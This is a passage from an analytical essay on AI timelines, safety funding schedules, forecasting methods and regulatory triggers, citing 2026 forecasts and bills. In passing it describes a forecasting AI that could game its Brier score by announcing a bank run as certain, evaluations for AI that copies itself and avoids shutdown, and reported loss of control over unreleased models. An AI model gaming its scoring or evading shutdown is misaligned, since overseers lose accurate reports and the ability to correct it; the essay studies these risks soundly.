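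Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the model to ask what more accurate timeline forecasts would be worth. The funder is unsure which of two distributions is right, a short one with a median of 2027 or a medium one from the forecasting site Metaculus with a median of 2039. The table shows how the combined forecast changes with the funder's confidence in the short distribution.

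| Probability given to the short distribution | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Cook found the best schedule for the funder's old belief and for its new one, then compared how well each would do if the new belief were right. According to the post's summary, a funder who was nearly certain of medium timelines and switches to short ones gains about 40%, while one who switches the other way gains about 20%. The post is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. In its later analysis, the greatest gains go to people who are wrongly confident in short timelines.

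If the funder's confidence changes by less than 10 percentage points, adjusting the spending schedule gains almost nothing. Near the best schedule, the last dollar does about as much good this year as next year, so moving a few dollars between years hardly matters. Even a change from 40% to 60% confidence gains very little, although it would probably feel like a big change of mind.

These gains assume that a funder has already discovered a mistake, so they overstate what a study of timelines is worth beforehand. A funder who gives the short distribution a 5% chance expects a 5% chance of the 40% gain, which is worth roughly 2% on average. The funders with the most to gain from studying timelines therefore see the least reason to pay for it, because they think a correction is unlikely.

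All these figures come from a 2022 model whose inputs were largely guesses. In another spending model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought a 2% discount rate was far too high for catastrophes unrelated to AI, and found it "super counterintuitive" that effort should peak after AGI's most likely arrival date. That paper's model can produce this result when the safety community grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls.

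### Inputs that events have overtaken

Some of the model's dates have passed. The short distribution gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2025, and by most definitions it had not arrived. Metaculus forecasters no longer hold the view that Cook borrowed from them. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* shows their average forecast falling from about 50 years away to about five over a five-year period. The gap between the two medians is still realistic, since some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. But the start of 2027 was just over four years away when Cook wrote and is now only weeks away, so a funder has far less time to change its schedule.

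The starting capital is also out of date. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders, and FTX collapsed the following month. Prospective funding is now much larger. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next $40 billion a year from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of safety research, depended on two AI companies' stock market listings. One of them, Anthropic, has since gone public. One year of that funding would be ten times the model's starting capital.

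The model treats the growth of capital as independent of timelines, but this money comes from AI shares, which will probably be worth most if AI advances quickly and least if progress stalls. The first question in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) is how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft thought the chance might be above 10%. A funder who holds AI shares in case timelines are long could therefore lose most of the money in the scenario it was saved for.

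### Broad timelines and a divided budget

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that most people should have a distribution over timelines wide enough to cover both short and long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many of their peers are wrong. Many of the experts are also very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading advocate of short timelines, gave a 28% chance that AI matching top experts at nearly everything would arrive in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring 65% of the probability in his forecast.

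If advanced AI arrives late, in 2035 for example, the leading companies, the technology and the government in Washington may all have changed, so Ord would put less into plans that depend on who is in charge today. More time also allows slow projects to grow. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. New research fields, doctorates and careers in government can take as long to produce results.

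Ord accepts that safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk may have focused too much on that possibility.

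This is an argument for dividing the community's effort, and it doesn't require each person to divide theirs. A simple model shows how the division might work. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, and that a funder splits its budget between work that helps only if AI comes early and work that helps only if it comes late. If p is the chance of an early arrival, and early work is k times as effective as late work when both get the same amount, the best split is:

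Share for early work = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

If the two are equally effective, the share is p. A funder that puts the chance at 20% should spend 20% of its budget on early work, or 50% if that work is four times as effective.

In the model, small errors in dividing the budget also do little harm. If the two kinds of work are equally effective and the right share for one is 60%, spending 50% on it does as much harm as losing 2% of the budget, while spending 10% when the right share is 90% does as much harm as losing 83%. Cook's much more complicated model has the same pattern, with large gains from correcting a confident mistake and almost none from fine-tuning.

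### Whether early work has more leverage

The newsletter Multiplier argues for concentrating on short timelines. It suggests that people ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, then give more weight to periods when their own work would make more difference. Its estimates of that timing come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after allowing for leverage |
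|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Early work has more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, and because it is easier to aim research at AI systems built by known companies with known methods.

The newsletter's example is a master's degree that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes a policy worker 40% more effective until 2036. Without the leverage weights, the student misses 15% of the important decisions and gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is worth doing. With the weights, the loss is 44% and the gain only about 17%. The newsletter admits that the weights may be totally wrong, as they come from a survey that asked a slightly different question. But the student doesn't need to know whether the first weight is 3 or 2, because skipping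 the degree is better whenever it is above 1.2.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) accepts that early work is neglected but counters that a longer wait gives the safety community time to grow and to understand the problem better. If resources grow at the 10% to 25% a year that Forethought reports for the effective altruism community, they would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

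Preventing an AI takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is good. Two contributors to the note estimated the chance of a near-best future, assuming no takeover, for three dates when AI might fully automate AI research. One gave 21% for 2027, 27% for 2035 and 14% for 2045. The other gave 4.4%, 6.8% and 4.3%. Both gave 2027 a lower chance than 2035 mainly because a few people might seize power, and 2045 a lower chance mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence. On these figures, cutting the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario would do as much good as cutting it by 1 point in the 2035 scenario.

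Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists could plausibly manage that, and should focus on short timelines. It favours dates closer to 2035 for funders, because a field short of skilled people can't quickly spend tens of billions of dollars well. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should perhaps focus on 2045. The contributors warn that their estimates might have favoured 2027 if they had made them on a different day. Their distinction between money and labour seems more reliable than the numbers, because it is based on how long it takes to hire and train people.

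The two sides also disagree about how the safety community currently divides its effort. Multiplier suggests that the division is probably not far from the weighted shares in the table. Tsvi, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, argues that the community puts too much into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. Both could be right about leverage in general and still give different advice about the next grant, because extra money does less good where a lot has already been spent.

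### The revisions of November 2026

For most of 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts fairly gradually. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

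Then METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

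On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

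The odds-times-leverage rule shows which plans should change after a revision of this size. The first threshold in the table is how effective early-only work must be, relative to late-payoff work in its own scenario. The second is how much better a slow project must be than one that helps immediately, if the slow project is worthless once AI arrives.

| Chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off | Leverage needed by early-only work | Advantage needed by the slow project |
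|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 times |
| 20% | 4 | 1.25 times |
| 35% | 1.9 | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 65% | 0.5 | 2.9 times |

Someone whose probability of short timelines rises from 20% to 50% should switch to early-only work if its leverage is between 1 and 4. Above 4, they should have been doing it already, and below 1, they should stay where they are. An author whose book is three times as valuable as their next-best project should still write it, even at 65%. If the book is only 1.5 times as valuable, they should write it at 20% but drop it at 50%.

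Projects that take longest to pay off lose the most value if timelines are short. Forethought lists outreach to school pupils and support for politicians in junior offices among the work that is much less valuable if AI research is automated by 2027. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, goes further, saying most non-technical safety workers have plans that are unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic wants them to campaign instead for a pause or much slower development.

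Safety researchers have reasons to shift their priorities less than the headline forecast suggests. METR studied one company and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The AI Futures Project's most aggressive earlier forecast had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one the project later inferred from METR's report. That surprise is a reason to expect AI sooner, but also to trust the model less, and part of the new forecast comes from the same model restricted to futures that match METR's estimates. Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had been wrong.

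The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down, though many safety workers are trying to do so. If AI has a 50% chance of arriving early without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance of early arrival is 35%. A successful pause would make doctoral students valuable again because they would have time to finish their training.

Revisions can also be reversed. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* made a forecast that its author moved away from and then returned to in November 2026, with a median around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's timelines had also lengthened before they shortened again. Someone who changed careers each time would have gone through two career changes only to end up where they began. That is a good reason to change new commitments before existing ones. For example, a foundation could stop offering five-year grants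 for work that needs all five years, without withdrawing funding from a student who graduates in the spring.

### What accuracy, information and robustness recommend

A funder who cared only about accuracy would adopt the timelines of the forecaster with the best record. This makes more sense for timelines than for extinction, because timeline questions resolve. In the simple budget model with equally effective work, it is exactly right, because the funder's loss from following a forecast is the forecast's logarithmic score. But it is hard to get enough outcomes in time. If one forecaster gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 and another gives 20%, its arrival by then would favour the first forecaster by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by 1.6 to 1. Either result would be weak evidence about which forecaster is better, and by then the funder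 would have spent its 2027 budget.

Learning more about leverage is often more valuable than learning more about timelines. Suppose a funder puts the chance of early AI at 20% and thinks early-only work is either twice or eight times as effective as late-payoff work, with equal probability. Counting late-payoff work as worth 1 if AI comes late, the funder expects 0.8 from late work and 1.0 from early work. If it could learn the true leverage first, it would expect 1.2, so that knowledge is worth 0.2. Suppose instead that the funder knows the leverage is 5 but thinks the chance of early AI is equally likely to be 15% or 25%. Learning the true chance is then worth only 0.05. These numbers are invented, but the guesses Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 also varied more for relative resources, from 1.4 to 30, than for relative probability, from 0.17 to 1.7. A funder could learn something about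 leverage by asking research groups what they would do with twice the money next year.

Some decisions can be made without more information about timelines. Cook thought actual spending in 2022 was below the best rate even for medium timelines, so a funder had reason to spend faster whichever timeline distribution was right.

A robust plan should do acceptably across the disputed range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. In the simple budget model, a funder who can't choose between a 20% and a 50% chance of early AI could put 35% of its money into early work. Whichever figure was right, this would do as much harm as losing about 5% of the budget, compared with 18% to 20%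 if the funder had chosen the wrong figure.

Hedging between early and late timelines has limits when work on one of them can achieve very little. Mowshowitz has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If he is right, work aimed at an early arrival may achieve little unless it buys time, and the higher odds of an early arrival would not be enough to justify giving that work a large share of the budget. In Cook and Corlouer's model, saving for a late arrival is only occasionally the better choice when AGI is likely to come soon. One example is when the chance of success is low now but would rise steeply with a few more decades of preparation.

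A robust plan also has to protect the money set aside for later. If a funder reserves 65% of its budget for late-payoff work but keeps all of that money in AI shares, a crash would leave the work underfunded just as it became more likely to matter. Selling some of the shares now would give up some gains if AI advances quickly, but in that case Forethought expects skilled people to be scarcer than money.

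## Choosing policies before the outcome is known

A funder can divide its money between early and late work and change the split every year, but a legislature that passes a licensing law can't correct itself as easily. The legislature also needs a forecast of how much the law would change the risk, as well as how large the risk is. A law that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9.9% would do a fifth as much good as one that cut the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, even though the first risk is ten times larger.

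The regulator's threshold formula, C / (a × L), includes this effect as a, the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents. Forecasters have paid much less attention to this effect than to the size of the risk. Karger and colleagues complain that forecasting tournaments mostly track trends and seldom include questions about how a policy would change them.

### Asking what a policy would do

A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government introduces a mask mandate than if it does not, because governments are more likely to introduce mandates when an outbreak is bad. Comparing these two forecasts is the obvious way to evaluate a mandate, but it can be misleading for this reason.

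In a hypothetical example that shows how large the error can be, severe and mild outbreaks are equally likely, and a mandate prevents a tenth of deaths in either case.

| | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without a mandate | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Deaths with a mandate | 360,000 | 90,000 |
| Chance that the government introduces one | 80% | 20% |

A perfect forecaster would predict an average of 306,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 160,000 if there is not. Someone who read the difference as the effect of the policy would conclude that mandates cause 146,000 deaths, when they actually prevent an average of 25,000.

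AI laws raise the same problem, because a legislature is more likely to pass a strict law after a frightening incident. Karger and colleagues' answer is to ask what would happen if the government introduced the policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Forecasters then don't have to think about what might have led the government to act. For AI, the wording might change like this:

- **Misleading:** If Congress passes a licensing law by 2028, what is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040?
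- **Better:** If a licensing law took effect today, for reasons unrelated to any new evidence about AI, what would that chance be?
- **For comparison:** What would it be if no such law took effect before 2040?

The third question matters because an ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the government will act later. In the mask example, the ordinary forecast is 233,000 deaths and the forecast with an immediate mandate is 225,000. That difference of 8,000 is only a third of the difference between an immediate mandate and no mandate. Karger and colleagues used an ordinary forecast as their baseline, so they measured the effect relative to what the government would probably do anyway. They suggest adding the third question for anyone who wants to measure the full effect.

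They also warn against asking about a delayed policy. A forecaster who was asked in March 2020 about a mandate starting in March 2021 would have had to imagine every way the pandemic might develop in between and estimate the mandate's effect in each case. AI may change even more in a year than the pandemic did.

### Scoring forecasts that steer the choice

Nobody will observe what the rejected policies would have done, however well an organiser words the questions. Reciprocal scoring avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes. An organiser who wants to use real outcomes can score only the forecast for the policy the government chose, and this can reward forecasters for lying.

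*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever a market rates as more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The market pays experts for improving its forecast of the option the company chooses and cancels all bets on the other.

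If the expert honestly lowers the solar forecast to 1/3, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the expert earns nothing. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast, and the company has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

A forecaster can gain from lying even without a market. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson (2024) repeats in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A decision maker chooses between one option with a 50% chance of success and another with a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker picks the first option and the forecaster expects a logarithmic score of 0.69, where lower is better. If the forecaster instead claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, the decision maker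 picks the second, whose result is more predictable, and the forecaster expects a score of 0.56. A forecaster scored this way on AI policy would have a reason to favour the policy with the most predictable result, even if that result was bad.

The known remedy is for the decision maker to give every option some chance of being chosen, then divide the score by that chance:

Score = ordinary score for the chosen option / probability of choosing that option

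The division makes up for how rarely the decision maker tries the unpopular options. On average, the forecaster earns as much as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts. In the energy example, the forecaster then earns an average of 0.22 by being honest and loses an average of 0.10 by lying, whatever probabilities the company uses.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can guarantee honest forecasts only if every option has a chance of being chosen. That chance can be tiny, but the scores then vary widely. The score for an option with a 1% chance is multiplied by 100, so a forecaster's reward depends mostly on luck. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies these volatile rewards and the occasional choice of a bad option as the method's main drawbacks. It proposes collecting forecasts of a stand-in quantity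 instead, so that the decision maker can choose without randomness.

No government would agree to release a model it believed was dangerous on the basis of a random draw. Hudson notes that people often cannot commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. Random selection suits smaller decisions that a regulator makes many times, such as which of 200 AI products to inspect this year. The regulator could also measure directly whether inspecting a product reduces later incidents, because chance alone would determine which products it inspected.

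Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. Each receives their ordinary score on the chosen option minus the average ordinary score of the others. If a forecaster steers the decision towards a more predictable option, everyone's ordinary score improves equally, so the forecaster gains nothing. With at least two forecasters and a suitable rule for combining their answers, the decision maker can choose the best option every time. However, the main theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If forecasters have different information, one may still gain by steering the decision towards the option that rivals have most badly misjudged.

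A decision maker could also ask one expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities, and pay the expert more the better things turn out. This needs no randomness, but the decision maker has to put a value on every outcome, and nobody could collect or withhold the reward after human extinction.

All of these methods assume that forecasters care only about their scores, but the people who know most about an advanced AI model usually work for the company that wants to sell it. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) presents scoring rules that compensate experts with a stake in the decision for what they would lose by answering honestly. That could work for a consultant who might lose a small contract, but a company that stands to lose billions if a regulator delays its model would need billions in compensation. A regulator would do better to get its forecasts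 from people without such a stake, even if they know less. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using market-like methods for real decisions as a hard problem.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A warning that people heed may look false afterwards, because the disaster does not happen. Sometimes no single forecast could have been right. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 6% without a safeguard and 3% with one, and a regulator requires the safeguard whenever the published forecast is above 4%. A forecast of 6% leads the regulator to act, which lowers the chance to 3%, while a forecast of 3% leads to no action and the chance stays at 6%. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, each with the action it assumes. Anyone evaluating the forecast later can then compare the outcome with the number for the action the regulator took.

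Forecasts can also make the predicted event more likely. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, so the AI could honestly report any of them, with very different results for the bank.

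Worse, honest forecasts do not earn the best score. Under the example's formula, honest forecasts of 10% or 90% have an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. A forecast of 100% would make a run 94.6% likely and have an expected score of 0.054, the lowest possible. A forecaster who cared only about the Brier score would therefore announce that the bank was certain to fail.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score almost never matches what the forecaster believes will happen once that report is public. In their simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and errors above 5% to 10% were common. The simulated worlds were very simple, so these figures are only a rough guide.

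The simulations with two outcomes cover only forecasts that reinforce themselves, such as a prediction of a bank run. AI warnings may more often make the predicted outcome less likely. The same equations can handle both cases. For example, 30% might be the one forecast of a disaster that matches the disaster's actual probability once the forecast is published.

| How the forecast affects the chance | Best-scoring report | Resulting chance |
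|---|---|---|
| Each extra point raises it by 0.2 points | 23% | 29% |
| No effect | 30% | 30% |
| Each extra point lowers it by 0.2 points | 33% | 29% |

When people respond to warnings by reducing the risk, a forecaster can get a better Brier score by exaggerating it, because a less likely disaster is easier to predict. The exaggeration here is small, but it would grow if people responded more strongly.

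For yes-or-no questions, an organiser who knows a limit on the forecast's influence can design a scoring rule that brings the forecaster's best report as close to honest as desired. But the stakes become absurd, since an error near one probability might cost the forecaster millions of dollars while an error of the same size near another might cost a few cents. For questions with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can bring the best report as close to honest as desired.

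Prediction markets do better in their analysis. If each trader is too small to move the price much, the market settles near a forecast that will come true. But it could settle on either 10% or 90% for the bank, and traders would have no reason to prefer the safer one. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people may organise their behaviour around a market's price before the market has proved accurate. A widely quoted price for "AI race by 2028" could plausibly affect governments this way.

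### The value of waiting

A government that has honest estimates of what each policy would do must still decide when to act. Waiting brings more evidence, but some harms can't be reversed.

In another invented example, a regulator is deciding whether to approve an AI system for general use. The system would bring benefits of 5 in its first year and 20 in later years. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also do 200 in irreversible damage. The expected damage is 20, so approving the system now is worth 25 − 20, or 5, which is better than banning it permanently.

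Waiting may be better than both. Suppose that in a year researchers will have a test that catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, the test would clear 830, of which 20 would be dangerous. Approving only those 830 would bring 16,600 in benefits and 4,000 in damage, a net benefit of 12.6 for each of the 1,000 systems. That is 7.6 more per system than immediate approval would bring, even though the regulator gives up a year of benefits.

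The case for waiting depends on the damage being impossible to stop once it begins. If the regulator could withdraw the system after a year, when only a tenth of the damage had occurred, approving it now and withdrawing it if it failed the test would be worth 16. Waiting is the better plan only if more than about 31% of the damage would occur in the first year. A regulator should therefore ask how quickly the damage would occur and whether anyone could withdraw the system. Withdrawal may be hard if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

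The evidence also has to be available without anyone using the system. If people can discover the danger only through use, the regulator learns nothing from a year's delay and loses 5. A trial with a tenth of the users would be worth 11.5 if it gave the same evidence and did a tenth of the damage. The assumption about damage is fair for bad medical advice but poor for help with biological weapons, where a single user might be enough to cause the full harm.

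A year without trouble is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose an AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous system would reveal itself within a year half the time, a year without trouble lowers that chance to 5.3%. If it would do so only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 9.5%.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a fuller version of this problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. They conclude that society should usually adopt a risky new technology gradually while learning about its dangers. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

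### How much risk growth could justify

Waiting also has a price. Charles Jones, another economist, compares the growth that AI might bring with the risk of extinction in *The AI Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society uses AI for T years and then stops for good. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly chance δ of extinction. Society chooses T to maximise:

Chance of survival × utility of consumption = e^(−δT) × u(e^(gT))

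Here u includes the value of being alive at all. One more year of AI makes survivors richer but puts everything they have at risk. The best time to stop is when:

Value of a year of life / yearly consumption = g / δ

Jones takes the left side to be about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table uses growth of 10% a year and two standard assumptions about that loss. Under the first, which economists call log utility, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to their welfare. Under the second, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

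| Yearly chance of extinction | Log utility: years of AI | Log utility: total risk | Faster-fading utility: years of AI | Faster-fading utility: total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

If AI carried a 1% yearly risk of extinction, a society with log utility would accept a total risk of one in three to become 55 times richer. Under the other assumption about how much people value extra wealth, it would stop using AI after four and a half years, when it was 57% richer. Disagreement about how much people value extra wealth therefore matters far more here than a modest error in the risk forecast.

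The model has one threshold that is the same under both assumptions. Society should not start at all if the yearly risk is above g / 6, or about 1.7%, so a forecaster who says 2% and one who says 5% would recommend the same policy.

The model leaves out learning, assumes that society can stop whenever it likes, and ignores future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. However, Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would also lengthen their lives, since they would then be weighing one threat to life against another.

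Governments should not expect evidence to settle the main disagreement soon, because the answer to even the best indicator question in the 2023 project would barely narrow the gap between the sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts by 2030. The two groups were much closer on what would happen over the next thousand years. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said the concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse in population and wellbeing in that period, and the sceptics gave 30%. Many sceptics therefore have reason to support preparation, but less reason to accept large sacrifices now.

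### Rules that act on a trigger

A government can also pass a rule today that takes effect only if an agreed event occurs. In the four-futures table, such a plan did well whenever danger came with a warning. This kind of plan can also appeal to people who disagree about the risk. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that METR or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. If the restrictions triggered by such a finding would cost 100, a sceptic would put the plan's expected cost at about 1. Someone who thinks the finding is likely gets protection in the cases that worry them most.

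Leading AI companies' safety frameworks mostly work this way. A company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. The company that would bear the burden of acting also does the measuring and usually makes the decision.

The timing of these triggers is also uncertain. On Cotra's reading, Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration by the time METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If outsiders can confirm only afterwards that a trigger was met, it can help them hold the company to account, but it doesn't give anyone time to prepare.

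US states have begun to put parts of this system into law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. More information lets outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises, but someone still needs the power to stop a dangerous model.

Three bills before Congress would create that power at the federal level. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

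| Bill | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Set safety standards, block models and limit how fast capabilities grow |

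The choice of what to measure affects how early each rule could act. Under the MONITOR Act, a company needs approval before releasing a model, but a model can do damage while only its developer is using it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company used a model internally. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses the pace of development, and it could in effect be used to ban fully automated AI research.

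A developer's own tests can be misleading, so it matters who does the testing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed very accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A regulator that relied only on a developer's tests could misjudge a dangerous model in the same way. The White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but an auditor who wants to be hired again may be reluctant to report bad news.

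Companies also try to influence who gets to decide. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

Even a well-chosen trigger helps only if there is enough time to respond:

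Time from the trigger to serious danger > time to detect it + time to decide + time to act

If a regulator tests models every six months, takes three months to decide and needs six months to put safeguards in place, it may need 15 months to respond. A trigger that normally comes two years before the danger is early enough. If AI progress doubles in speed, those two years become one, and the same trigger comes too late. The regulator would have to either set the trigger at a lower level of ability and accept more false alarms, or prepare its response in advance.

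By this test, the SAFE AI Act's timetable is its weakest part. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher before then, unless someone slows development. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt development or deployment, but would have to rely on whatever evidence was available before the new testing system existed.

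Congress may take far longer. In September, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that three earlier proposals, including one to ban superintelligence, had no timetable for a vote. If a bill is designed to take effect after a specific event, it cannot protect anyone when that event happens before Congress votes.

### Resilience and early limits

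Some researchers would put less weight on controlling AI models and more on making society harder to damage. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society, but expect this to happen only as fast as people and organisations change. They favour many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and say resilience is the most neglected and "must become central". Resilience might mean fixing vulnerable software, watching for new diseases or keeping backup systems for hospitals.

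Better disease monitoring suits a government facing uncertain forecasts because it helps whether a pathogen comes from an AI user, a laboratory accident or a bat. It also helps against misuse of models from foreign companies that ignore American law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* proposes measures of this kind in reply to a critic who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify restricting what companies release. The essay emphasises the downsides of such restrictions, but also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

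Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change slowly and think they need serious reform. This is a serious difficulty for building resilience, which is itself institutional change and so may come too slowly for the same reasons that they expect AI's effects to be gradual. If AI's most dangerous uses need only a few people and no institutional change, an attack could come well before defences are ready.

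Supporters of early limits argue that companies can't be left to set their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory government standards and mandatory independent audits, because companies decide what their voluntary promises cover. Limits on development can also prevent harms that no society could recover from, but only if they take effect in time and cover the relevant developers.

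The next table compares the two approaches for a 10% chance of a disaster that would cause 200 in damage. Resilience costs 1 and averts 30% of the damage. Limits cost 5 and avert 80% if they come in time, but nothing if they are late. When a government does both, resilience averts 30% of the damage that limits don't avert. Each cell shows the expected damage averted minus the cost, so higher is better.

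| Chance that limits come in time | Resilience only | Limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 11 | 11.2 |

With these invented figures, resilience is worth adding to limits in every row. Limits are worth adding to resilience only if they have more than about a 45% chance of coming in time. People who disagree about limits could therefore make progress by estimating how soon a law would take effect and how many developers it would cover, which is easier than agreeing on the chance of extinction.

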